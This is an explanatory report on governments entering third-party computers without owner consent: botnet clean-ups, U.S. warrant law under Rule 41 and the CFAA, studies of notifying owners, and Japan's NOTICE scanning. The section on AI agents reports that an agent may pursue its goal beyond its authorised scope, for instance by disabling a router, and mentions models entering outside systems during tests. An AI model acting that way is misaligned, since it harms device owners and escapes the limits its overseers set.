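# Government use of AI agents on privately owned computers without the owner's consent

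## What it means for a state to act on someone else's computer

Police and security agencies sometimes enter computers owned by people or companies they are not investigating. They delete malicious software, change settings or collect evidence without first asking the owner. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced one such case, Operation Masquerade, involving home and small-office routers in more than 23 American states. Russian military intelligence had used stolen passwords to change a setting on these routers without the owners' knowledge. When certain people tried to open their email, the change allowed a Russian server to intercept the connection and harvest their passwords. With a court's permission, the FBI sent the routers commands that restored the setting, blocked the Russians' access and collected evidence of what they had done.

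A router like this is a third-party computer, meaning a device, such as a server, router or phone, that belongs neither to the state nor to the suspect or attacker. Owner consent means that the person or organisation that owns or runs the device gave permission before the state acted on it. The FBI did not have the owners' consent, and told them through their internet providers.

An agency that repairs a computer before the owner has agreed is guessing that the owner would consent. Most people probably would accept a free repair, but *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021), a study of how governments should judge such measures, warns against treating an operation as cooperative just because it helps the owner.

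### How a botnet works

Many of these operations target botnets, which are sets of infected devices that an attacker commands together without their owners' knowledge. The attacker first gets malware onto each device through a flaw in its software, with a stolen password, or by tricking someone into downloading it. The malware then connects to a command server, the computer the attacker uses to send orders, and every connected device carries them out. Infected routers and cameras keep working, so their owners have little reason to check them.

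The orders vary in what they do. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, described in the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras, routers and the like. Their operators used them to disable targets by flooding them with traffic, and rented them to other criminals for the same purpose. Some of the floods reached about 30 terabits per second. A single web camera could supply only a tiny part of that, so little that its owner would hardly notice.

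In November 2026, American authorities and their partners disrupted Gootloader, a family of malware. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), its operators used infected computers to infect others, then sold ransomware gangs access to the newly infected ones. These gangs lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Ransomware attacks that used it hit at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

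A third use is to hide where traffic comes from. A spy who sends traffic through a router in Ohio looks, to the target, like somebody in Ohio. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes home-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had linked for this purpose into a network called the KV botnet. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) recounts that the hackers worked for China and were probing American infrastructure. The routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

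The main argument for acting without consent is that an infected device belongs to a victim but is also used to attack others, and the person best placed to fix it bears little of the damage. The owner's own network can also be at risk. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Kimwolf, one of the four botnets of March 2026, could infect devices behind the protection of a user's internal network.

### A ladder of actions

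An agency that "hacks a router" may be doing anything from learning that the device is infected, without entering it, to disabling the device permanently. The table lists these actions from least to most intrusive.

| Action | What it touches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning from outside | The replies a device gives to anyone who connects to it | The agency misidentifies the device; a fragile one crashes |
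| Redirecting malware traffic | Messages between the malware and its command server | The infection stays; the agency's server receives victims' addresses and perhaps their data |
| Ordering malware to delete itself | The malicious program on the device | The original hole stays open; an unfamiliar version misbehaves |
| Changing settings | The way the device works for its owner | The owner loses a connection or a function they relied on |
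| Installing a patch (a software repair) | The device's own software | The update fails and the device stops working |
| Copying data | Files, logs or traffic records | The agency takes private material, and nobody can untake it |
| Disabling the device | Everything the device does | The owner loses internet access, or whatever else depended on it |

The order is a judgement, and a reader could reasonably disagree with it. Herpig counts a measure as intrusive if it interferes with the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which covers snooping, altering and breaking alike. An engineer who fears breakage would rank patching above copying. Copying ranks higher here because Herpig also considers reversibility, meaning whether the owner or the state can undo a change without losing data or the device. An owner can often undo a changed setting, but no one can undo what an agency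 has learned from a copied file.

The March 2026 operation stayed mostly on the second rung. Investigators seized domain names and virtual servers, which cut the botnets off from their operators. This method doesn't require access to the owners' devices, but it leaves the malware on them, so a criminal who regained control of the channel could start again.

The FBI went a step further against the KV botnet. It used the malware's own communication protocol to find infected routers and send them a command to delete the malware, which Edgar describes as turning the botnet against itself. This is an example of remote clean-up, which means deleting or disabling malware on a device over the internet. Remote clean-up can leave a device open to reinfection. In 2021 the FBI removed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a machine remotely, from hundreds of business email servers in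 the United States, but it did not patch the servers. As Herpig points out, attackers could have used the same vulnerability to install another web shell.

A single operation often involves actions at several of these levels. In January 2024 the FBI cleaned hundreds of routers that the same Russian unit was using. According to the Justice Department (2024), the FBI copied and deleted malicious files, changed firewall rules in a way that owners could reverse, and temporarily collected routing data, which records where traffic went but not its content. Approval for "removal of malware" would have covered only some of these actions.

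Press coverage can also confuse one rung with another. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* used the word "patched" for Operation Masquerade. According to the Justice Department, the FBI's commands reset settings and blocked the attackers' route in, and the department still urged owners to install the latest firmware (the software built into the router) themselves. The difference matters because owners could undo the FBI's changes with the router's reset button, whereas a bad firmware update may leave a device that resetting can't fix.

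Attackers can also interfere with these operations. While the FBI was disrupting a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, the hackers tried to stop it and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Operators who assume that a device is inactive may find that an attacker is sending it commands at the same time.

### Why entry is a crime by default

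Suppose a well-meaning neighbour did what the FBI did and guessed the password of the router next door, logged in and deleted the malware. In the United States, that neighbour would risk serious liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice includes nearly every device connected to the internet.

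Two of its offences fit the neighbour's actions. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. Reading the router's list of files would be enough. The second is knowingly sending a command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage is defined broadly, as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program ...". Malware is a program, so deleting it impairs its availability. A court might be reluctant to accept so literal a reading, but neither offence has an exception for good intentions.

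A first offence of simple access carries up to one year in prison. Intentional damage that affects ten or more protected computers within a year carries up to ten years, and a useful botnet clean-up reaches ten computers almost at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that the maximum is life imprisonment if intentional damage to a computer results in death.

The law treats the FBI agent differently from the neighbour because of section 1030(f). Under that subsection, the Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or by an American intelligence agency. An older Justice Department prosecution manual treats such activity as outside the Act.

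Section 1030(f) lifts a prohibition only for "lawfully authorized" activity. It grants no power itself, so an agency must find its authority elsewhere. For the clean-ups of infected routers, that authority came from a warrant, a judge's written permission for a search or seizure, limited to what it names. According to Edgar, the warrant has to supply all the legal authority because Congress has never passed a law specifically for such operations. The exception also leaves the Constitution's limits on searches in place. It does not name foreign police forces, and whether it covers a private contractor working for the FBI is a separate dispute.

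The Act lets people sue for certain losses, but only when someone has violated it. An operation covered by the exception in section 1030(f) does not violate the Act, so if the operation breaks an owner's router, the owner must look for a remedy under another law.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, and mentioned the use of AI agents to take data unlawfully. The order creates no new crimes, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains. It also leaves the lawful powers of government agencies unchanged, so an agency that wants to send an AI agent into someone's router gains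 no authority from it. If the agency goes ahead and its authorisation is defective, it will have done what the President asked prosecutors to pursue.

### Fixed commands and AI agents

In Operation Masquerade, the FBI sent only fixed commands, which are written in advance and do the same thing on every device. Engineers first tested them on the affected router models and their firmware. A judge, or an expert advising one, can in principle read such a command line by line and know what it is meant to do on the device.

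An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using software tools. An official might give it the goal "remove this malware and leave everything else working". The agent would log in to a router, list the running programs, decide which look malicious, try to stop one, read the error message, and try another way. On the next router, it might take different steps. The official has approved the goal and perhaps the tools, but not the specific steps, because the agent chooses them as it works.

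Using an agent is attractive because third-party computers differ in model, age and how fully they have been updated. Herpig gives the example of a removal tool whose makers tested it only on the latest software version, so it may malfunction on older ones. An agent could check the version first and then stop or adjust, while a fixed command would run regardless.

The same ability is also the source of the worry. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that an agent with no malicious intent may pursue its assigned goal by methods that go beyond its authorised scope, meaning the devices, data and actions that its authorisation covers. A fixed command stays on the rungs of the ladder that its makers wrote into it. An agent that fails to delete the malware might reasonably conclude that changing a setting or disabling the router would also achieve the goal, and it can climb to a higher rung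 unless something prevents it. In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed real cases in which their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests.

Automation is older than AI agents and easily confused with them. A program can spread between computers without human direction and still do the same thing on each one. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a US appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, use the decision as a guide to AI agents, but note that Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's rules on intent for human beings, and that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Two months later, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions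 raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear-cut answer in existing law.

### Three purposes

A state may enter a computer to protect the public, gather evidence or attack an adversary, and the law treats these purposes differently even when the state takes the same technical steps.

The purpose of a clean-up is protection. Edgar argues that the FBI's router warrants look like ordinary criminal warrants but serve this different purpose, because the devices belong to innocent people and the foreign hackers will almost certainly never be tried. Edgar wants Congress to authorise clean-ups under a separate statute, provided that the operation copies no other data from the device.

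When the state enters a computer to gather evidence, its purpose is to copy data. In the Playpen case, the FBI took over a hidden website that distributed child abuse images, then sent software to the computers of visitors, who were suspects, to reveal their real internet addresses. This led to well over 100 arrests. Edgar wants this kind of hacking studied separately and kept out of any law on clean-ups because the risks to privacy are much greater.

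Attack is the purpose whose status in domestic law is least settled. Herpig classes operations meant to punish or retaliate as offensive and usually military, not as defence. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum in August 2026 directing the government to authorise vetted companies to carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against suspected foreign criminal hackers. Section 1030(f) covers investigative, protective and intelligence activity but does not mention attack, so a disruptive operation must qualify as one of those three or rest on another legal authority. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang argue in *Cyber Offense* (2026) that the line between offence and defence is disappearing while the law still depends on it.

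A single operation can also combine these purposes. In Masquerade, the FBI reset the router to protect its owner and the people whose email passed through it, and collected traces of the Russian activity as evidence. It sent both kinds of command to the same router under the same court authorisation. A judge who asks only about the operation's overall purpose will be told "protection", which is true but leaves out the evidence collection.

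## Deciding whether action without consent is needed

An official who receives a request to enter third-party computers should first ask whether something less intrusive would work in time. *No Server Left Behind* (Iftimie, 2021) compares the situation to one at a crime victim's house, where police would normally knock before turning up with a warrant. Similarly, under Justice Department rules, investigators shouldn't use a search warrant for documents held by an uninvolved third party if a request, a subpoena or another "less intrusive alternative means" would get them without compromising the investigation. The rules allow for urgency, for instance when immediate seizure would prevent injury or damage to property. They cover documents rather than malware clean-ups, but the analogy is a good one.

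### Telling owners directly

The first difficulty is finding the owner. A scan of the internet reveals a device's numerical address but not its owner's name, so anyone who wants to warn the owner usually emails the contact registered for that address or website.

Researchers tested whether emailing the people responsible for vulnerable machines speeds up patching after Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public in April 2014. Three weeks later, 588,686 machines were still vulnerable. The researchers emailed 4,648 contacts responsible for 212,805 of them, writing to half the contacts nine days before the other half. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had patched at least one machine, against 26.8% of those not yet emailed. Both groups eventually reached about 57%. Because these figures count contacts, the share of machines patched may have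 been lower.

That is about as well as email has done, and the flaw had received heavy press coverage. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) points out that the researchers left out 56% of the vulnerable machines because they were embedded devices, which their administrators probably had no way to fix. That exclusion matters here because routers and cameras are embedded devices.

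Later email campaigns mostly did worse. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) wrote to network operators about exposed industrial control systems and other faults, and at best 18% fixed them. A 2024 campaign covered 15,046 misconfigured servers that handle data from connected devices, and 2.25% were fixed. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) put the usual rate for websites at 20 to 30% and interviewed 24 hosting companies and web agencies. Most received such notices and dealt with them routinely, but they didn't think they were responsible for fixing vulnerabilities in customers' websites, and low hosting fees gave them little reason to try.

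Letters work better than emails at getting owners to fix a problem. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, randomly assigned 1,359 German website operators, all of whom were accidentally exposing files, to receive a letter, an email or nothing. A month later, 59% of those sent letters had fixed the problem, compared with 40% of those sent emails and 4.3% of those sent nothing. Five hundred letters cost about €400. Letters would be harder to use for home routers, because their owners don't publish a postal address for them, as German law requires website operators to do for their sites.

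Most of the operators who acted did so within two weeks. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) reports a similar pattern from a larger German trial about a privacy setting. Within two months, 56.6% of the owners who received a notice had complied, compared with 9.2% of a control group, and a large portion of those who complied after a notice did so in the first seven days. Most owners who respond to a notice therefore do so within a week or two, so an agency gains little by waiting much longer.

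These were easy faults to fix. A more recent trial, *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, is closer to a government clean-up because it involved 581 German websites that hackers had already compromised. The notices came from a university, a hosting company or Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, with a reminder two weeks later. After eight weeks 58% of the sites were still compromised, and it made little difference who had sent the notice. The researchers interviewed 42 owners who hadn't acted, many of whom had overlooked the message or taken it for spam. In earlier interviews, owners had named the police more often than anyone else as a suitable sender, but the researchers couldn't arrange for a police force to take part. We therefore don't know whether notices from the police would work better, though a police force could test this at little cost.

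### Going through internet providers

An internet provider knows which customer is using an IP address, so it is the obvious way to reach the owners of most infected household devices. According to *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, more than 87% of devices infected by botnets of this kind are on broadband networks.

Besides writing to customers, a provider can quarantine them, so that their browsers show little except a page explaining the problem. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, tried this with a medium-sized provider whose customers had vulnerable devices. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that 86.6% of quarantined customers fixed the fault, compared with 75.1% of those who only got an email. Even the email rate is far above what strangers achieve when they notify owners. Quarantine doesn't access or change the device, but officials shouldn't treat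 it as harmless, because it cuts off a connection that someone may be relying on for a medical alarm.

Warnings can also go through national incident response teams, which many governments run to coordinate repairs. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three rounds of notices about a fault in the internet's naming system, one of which went to 168 national teams. Owners eventually fixed about 98% of the vulnerable domains but only 54% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that answer queries about domains. One nameserver can serve many domains, which may explain the gap. The rounds were months apart, so the results are better evidence that notices work for a chronic weakness than for an attack in progress.

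### Japan's NOTICE programme

Japan has gone furthest in building a national system for warning owners. Its parliament amended the law governing the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, to let the institute look for devices with weak passwords. According to NICT, the change took effect in November 2018 for five years, and the survey, called NOTICE, began in February 2019. Parliament removed the time limit in December 2023. Since April 2024 the institute's duties have also covered devices with flawed firmware and devices that malware has already infected.

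Eto and Kasama describe the procedure in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years*. NICT scans the addresses of participating providers and identifies the type of each device that replies. If the device asks for a login, NICT tries about 600 common combinations of user name and password. When one works, NICT sends the address and time to the provider, which identifies and warns the customer.

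By December 2023 the survey covered about 112 million addresses at 82 providers. In fiscal year 2023 NICT sent providers 61,845 notices, including repeats, so the number of separate owners warned was probably lower. For two common remote-login methods, the monthly count of devices with guessable passwords fell about 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. Eto and Kasama think the number of repairs was higher than this drop, since people kept connecting new weak devices. But the survey had no control group, and owners would have thrown away some of the old devices even without a notice.

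The programme drew criticism over privacy and citizens' rights. Technology Decisions' *Japan to test for vulnerable IoT devices* reported NICT's response that testers would not intrude on any device and would collect only what the survey needed. NICT advertised the survey on public transport and in appliance shops but, according to Infosec Institute's *Japan’s IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices*, didn't tell individual owners that it would test their devices.

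NICT's answer is hard to accept in full. Someone who guesses a password and logs in has entered the device, however briefly. Under NOTICE, NICT makes this small intrusion without the owner's consent so that someone can then ask the owner to act. This is still much easier to defend than a clean-up, because NICT changes nothing on the device and parliament approved the practice in advance, at first with an end date.

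The warnings have the same problem as the German ones. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026) describes a study in which NICT watched people go through an inbox containing a NOTICE warning. Only 5% said it caught their attention. When participants read it, 83% thought it was suspicious or spam. Providers also told NICT that businesses respond quickly while individuals are hard to reach, and that customers can't act on a warning that doesn't identify the device at fault.

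By December 2025, 96 providers had joined. But Japan's computer emergency coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, still recorded attack traffic from compromised devices in Japan up to March 2026, according to its *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026). The sources it identified included surveillance cameras and video recorders.

### Updates and filters

A manufacturer can sometimes repair thousands of devices without the state accessing any of them, and an owner who has switched on automatic updates has already agreed to this sort of change. Takashima describes a Japanese-made router that malware was using to spread. After the manufacturer released corrected firmware and NOTICE warnings went out, the number of these routers sending out infection traffic fell from about 6,000 to 2,000. In another case, routers built into apartment walls had a settings page that anyone on the internet could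 open. The buildings' provider blocked outside access to the page, and detections fell to about a tenth of their previous level.

The provider's filter needed no action from residents and no entry into their routers. Before approving anything more intrusive, an official should ask why a similar measure wouldn't work.

Updates can't help when the manufacturer has stopped making them, as with the old Cisco and Netgear routers in the KV botnet. Old devices stay in use for years. In December 2025, fewer than 10% of the devices whose web logins NICT could guess had gone on sale after Japan's security standards for such equipment took effect. An update may also close the security hole but leave the intruder's program in place, which is how hundreds of Exchange email servers stayed infected in 2021 after weeks of public warnings.

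### Seizing domains and redirecting traffic

If owners can't or won't act, an agency can disrupt the attacker's side of the connection. Malware often finds its command server by looking up a domain name, so seizing that name cuts off the attacker's orders. The devices stay infected, as they did in March 2026. Seizure also does little against a botnet whose devices pass orders to one another with no central server.

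Police can also point the seized domain name at a harmless server they control. Infected devices then connect to it, which gives the police a list of addresses to pass on to providers. In the 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet, the Justice Department's replacement servers also sent each infected computer a command to temporarily stop running the malware. Iftimie stresses that these servers replied only to computers that had contacted them, and that owners could opt out.

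In the Kelihos operation of 2017, the FBI mapped infected machines and passed their addresses to providers. It did the same in January 2019 with Joanap, a botnet that American authorities blamed on North Korean hackers. Court orders allowed FBI and Air Force investigators to join the botnet and find its other members using the malware's signals. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the investigators collected addresses and some "ancillary" information. The Justice Department planned to tell owners through their providers, and to contact a computer directly if it had no router or firewall in front of it.

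Civil liberties groups were uneasy even though the FBI removed nothing. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to hacking the victim a second time. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the FBI's powers "inherently invasive", though he was glad the court had narrowly limited what the FBI could collect. The objection has some force, because a map of vulnerable computers is itself sensitive. But the practical weakness is that Kelihos and Joanap both ended with providers sending customers warnings, which many customers ignore.

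### Is there still time to ask?

Attackers are getting faster. Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that they start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. In 2018 they started 63 days after the patch, and the average became negative in 2024, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious, newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the American government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5.

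Rapid7 attributes much of this to AI and automation. That's plausible, but the figures don't isolate AI's share. A negative average reflects attackers who knew about a flaw before the public did, so it doesn't measure how fast AI can turn a public announcement into an attack. The government list records when officials confirmed exploitation, which may be well after it began. The direction still seems clear enough. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office warned infrastructure operators in *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (May 2026) that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could make attacks much faster and larger. It also expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws faster.

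The five-day median time to exploitation is mostly the wrong measure of whether there is time to ask owners. It measures how long an uninfected device has before it is exploited. In a clean-up, the attacker is already inside, so the time available depends on when the botnet will next do serious harm. Gootloader had been infecting computers for years before the authorities disrupted it, and the five-day median doesn't show whether there was time to write to its victims.

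Faster exploitation strengthens the case for protecting devices before attackers reach them. Deleting malware without fixing the vulnerability is also harder to justify, because the attacker can come back sooner.

A simpler way to check a claim of urgency is to compare it with the time the agency needs to test its commands and apply to a court. If that takes three weeks, owners could have had a letter for three weeks, and the trials suggest that most of those willing to act would have done so by then. Suppose 10,000 routers carry the malware and a quarter of their owners act. The agency would still have 7,500 to deal with, but it would access 2,500 fewer routers without consent, and it would have evidence that asking wasn't enough.

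Secrecy is the better reason for not asking first. An attacker who controls a router may see the warning, or notice thousands of owners resetting their devices, and then move elsewhere or strike early. This danger will sometimes be real, but it is easy to assert, so the agency should have to explain how the particular attacker would find out and what they could do in response.

### What a necessity statement should answer

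The agency should put its case in writing before anyone approves entry. An approving official could reasonably expect answers to these questions:

1. What harm will these devices cause if the agency does nothing, how soon, and what is the evidence for that date?
2. Who has tried to warn the owners, through which channel, and how many fixed the problem? If nobody has tried, why not?
3. Have providers agreed to warn, filter or quarantine the affected customers, and what happened when they did?
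4. Does a fix exist that the manufacturer or an ordinary owner could apply?
5. Would seizing domains or redirecting traffic prevent the harm, and for how long?
6. If the agency says a warning would tip off the attacker, how would the attacker learn of it, and what could they do next?
7. How long has the agency known about the infection, and what kept it from contacting owners while it prepared the operation?
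8. For the devices that remain, why is each proposed action necessary, and would a step lower on the ladder be enough?
9. What change, such as a new patch or the arrest of the operators, would make entry unnecessary, and who will check for it on the day?

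## Getting a warrant in the United States

An agency that can show why it must act without the owner's consent still needs legal authority. The FBI now usually seeks it under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. The FBI applies to a magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles warrants and other early steps in criminal cases.

### What Rule 41 requires

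The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows a warrant only if an officer shows probable cause under oath. The warrant must also specify what officers may search and take, a requirement called particularity. Under Rule 41, an FBI agent makes the case in an affidavit (a sworn statement), and the judge decides without hearing from the computers' owners. Probable cause is a fairly low standard. Edgar points out that the Supreme Court treats it as a matter of probabilities and common sense.

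Until December 2016, the rule also normally let a magistrate judge authorise searches only in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the federal court system. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) lists four exceptions: property that might leave the district before the search, terrorism investigations, tracking devices installed in the district, and American territories and diplomatic premises. None of them covered an infected router in another state. To search every machine in a large botnet, the Justice Department might have had to file nearly the same application in all 94 districts.

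*A Warrant to Hack* (Lerner, 2016) traces the change to a 2013 case. The FBI asked Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, for permission to hack a computer that unknown fraudsters were using at an unknown location. Smith refused because he couldn't tell whether the computer was in his district, and because the FBI hadn't explained how it would find the right machine without searching innocent people's. Five months later, the Justice Department proposed amending the rule. The Supreme Court adopted the amendment in April 2016, and it took effect that December after Congress failed to pass bills that would have blocked it.

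The amendment lets a single magistrate judge authorise remote searches outside the judge's district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. The FBI uses the second, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), for clean-ups. It applies when officers are investigating the crime of damaging computers, and the computers they want to search have already been damaged this way and are in at least five districts.

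The legal definition of damage is broad enough to include an infection. A router that is only vulnerable doesn't qualify, so the FBI can't use this provision to protect devices before an attacker reaches them. A botnet confined to four districts doesn't qualify either, although the FBI could apply for a separate warrant in each district.

People disagreed from the start about how much the amendment did. The Justice Department's *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2016) said that it dealt only with venue, meaning which court may consider an application. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafted the amendment, agreed in its explanatory note and left courts to decide later how specific a remote warrant must be. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the old rule hadn't explicitly mentioned remote searches, so the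 amendment would also write that authority into the rule. In public hearing testimony published by the U.S. Courts, a witness called the amendment a procedural tweak only "on its face".

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2016), a digital rights group, wanted to drop the provision on damaged computers. It feared that government hacking would further damage poorly maintained machines in hospitals or power systems. The Justice Department replied that it tests its tools beforehand, and that no police work is free of unintended consequences.

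If the department is right that the amendment concerns only venue, the FBI's power to delete anything must come from the older law of search and seizure, not from the amendment.

### Coreflood and the civil route

In the first big American operation of this kind, the Justice Department relied on a temporary restraining order, a short-term civil order from a court, rather than a search warrant to send a stop command to victims' computers. The target was Coreflood, a botnet that recorded people's keystrokes and stole their banking details. In April 2011 the department sued 13 unnamed operators for fraud and illegal interception, according to its *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. It used warrants to seize five command servers and 29 domain names.

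Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the government's replacement servers had to keep sending the command to stop it. In the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), prosecutors told the court that they would uninstall the malware only for owners who consented in writing. They didn't ask the court to authorise this, because they thought the owner's consent was enough. The court then extended its order, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011).

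Within ten days, daily signals from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90%. Signals from infected computers abroad fell by more than 75%, even though the government sent no stop command there, so the command probably wasn't the main cause. Prosecutors suggested that the seizures had stopped Coreflood from updating itself, which let antivirus companies catch up. Edgar reports a drop from almost 800,000 infected machines to under 100,000, but these look like the government's counts of daily signals, and one computer could send several a day.

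Stopping Coreflood even temporarily was useful. One hospital network found it on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could concentrate on repairs instead of rushing to stop the loss of data.

The court issued the order under two statutes that let courts stop fraud and illegal interception, and "take such other action" as needed to prevent continuing and substantial injury. That wording is about preventing harm, so it suits a clean-up better than a rule about searches does. The Justice Department used the same statutes against the Gameover Zeus botnet in 2014 and Dridex in 2015.

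It did so again in 2017 against the Kelihos botnet, whose infected computers sent one another lists of addresses to contact. The FBI planned to join these exchanges and spread the address of its own server until the infected computers contacted only that server. In the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017), prosecutors relied mainly on the civil statutes. They also asked for a search warrant "in an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that one of these steps amounted to searching or seizing a victim's computer.

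The civil route wasn't necessarily stricter, since prosecutors argued in the same memorandum that they didn't have to meet the usual tests for an injunction. But in Coreflood the government stopped the malware under a court order and deleted it only with consent, a distinction it dropped ten years later.

### The Microsoft Exchange operation

In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, the business email software, and installed web shells on the servers that ran it. Microsoft published a warning on 2 March. The FBI's affidavit, attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), cites reports that the hackers had compromised at least 60,000 customers worldwide. Many owners removed the web shells themselves, but a scan on 31 March found that hundreds remained on American servers. The FBI agent who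 wrote the affidavit thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove theirs. The web shells were hard to find because each had its own file name and location, and some owners lacked the skill to remove them.

The FBI asked a court in Texas for permission to enter the servers, copy the web shells and delete them. It wanted access at any hour for 14 days from about 9 April. It also asked the court to seal the papers and let it delay telling the owners for up to 30 days.

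FBI staff would connect to each web shell at its web address, enter its password and save a copy as evidence. They would then send a one-line command through the web shell to make the server delete the web shell's file. The command would differ between servers only in the file's name and location. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where it removed the web shell without affecting other files or services, and had briefed an outside expert on the code.

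Two attachments set the warrant's limits. Attachment A listed the full address of every web shell. Attachment B allowed the FBI to copy and delete those web shells, but not to copy anything else or alter how the servers worked.

The FBI had finished the operation by 13 April, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* (2021). The Justice Department (2021) said it had removed web shells from "hundreds" of computers and called the operation a success. In a notice to businesses, the FBI (2021) said it had removed the shells from as many systems as it could, which suggests that some attempts failed.

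The FBI didn't patch the original flaws or look for other malware that the hackers might have installed through the web shells. An intruder could therefore still have controlled a server after the FBI removed the web shells from it.

Prosecutors justified the secrecy by saying that hackers who learned of the plan might destroy evidence or alter the web shells before the FBI reached them. That reason no longer applied once the operation was over, and on 13 April they asked the court to unseal most of the papers. The public version includes the command the FBI sent, but it still omits the exact number of web shells, the servers' addresses and the name of whoever identified them. The redactions also cover a passage that apparently explains how the FBI got the passwords.

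### Is deleting malware a seizure?

Rule 41 lets officers search computers and "seize or copy" information, but it doesn't mention deletion or repair. The Justice Department justifies deleting malware by treating it as evidence of a crime and as a tool for committing it, both of which officers may seize. Seizing drugs takes them away from the dealer, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the FBI also has to delete the original to take a web shell away.

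Iftimie, a former Justice Department national security official, defended this reasoning on the legal website Lawfare. He compared the deletion to seizing narcotics in a drug bust and argued that seizure had never meant only making copies. In its affidavit on the KV botnet, the FBI likewise described removing the malware as part of the "search and seizure". The wording of the rule gives this some support because it mentions seizing and copying separately, so seizing presumably means more than copying.

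Joel Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor and former privacy officer at the National Counterterrorism Center, objected in a Bloomberg Law column that Rule 41 exists to gather evidence, whereas the real purpose here was to remove the malware. He argued that an investigator who wanted evidence would have stopped long before searching more than 100 victims' servers, because the later copies would add almost nothing.

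The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has an exception for law enforcement, but the exception grants no power of its own, so Schwarz thought the FBI's authority could come only from the warrant. He added that 22 senators had raised concerns in 2016 about using Rule 41 to clean computers. He wanted Congress to amend the Act or pass a new law.

Schwarz is surely right about the purpose, but that doesn't make the seizure unlawful. Police who seize drugs also want to keep them off the street. His claim that the 2016 amendment had nothing to do with cleaning computers is less convincing, because the Justice Department said publicly before it took effect that agents might use such warrants to disrupt a botnet and restore owners' control of their machines.

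He also imagined the FBI deleting copies of a film from private networks because Saudi Arabia objected to it. The botnet provision wouldn't allow that, because it covers only computers that someone has damaged. Edgar's version of this worry is stronger. If the FBI can delete malware because it is a tool of crime, the same reasoning could apply to file-sharing or encryption software, provided that Congress outlawed the software and the rule's drafters widened the circumstances in which the FBI may search remotely.

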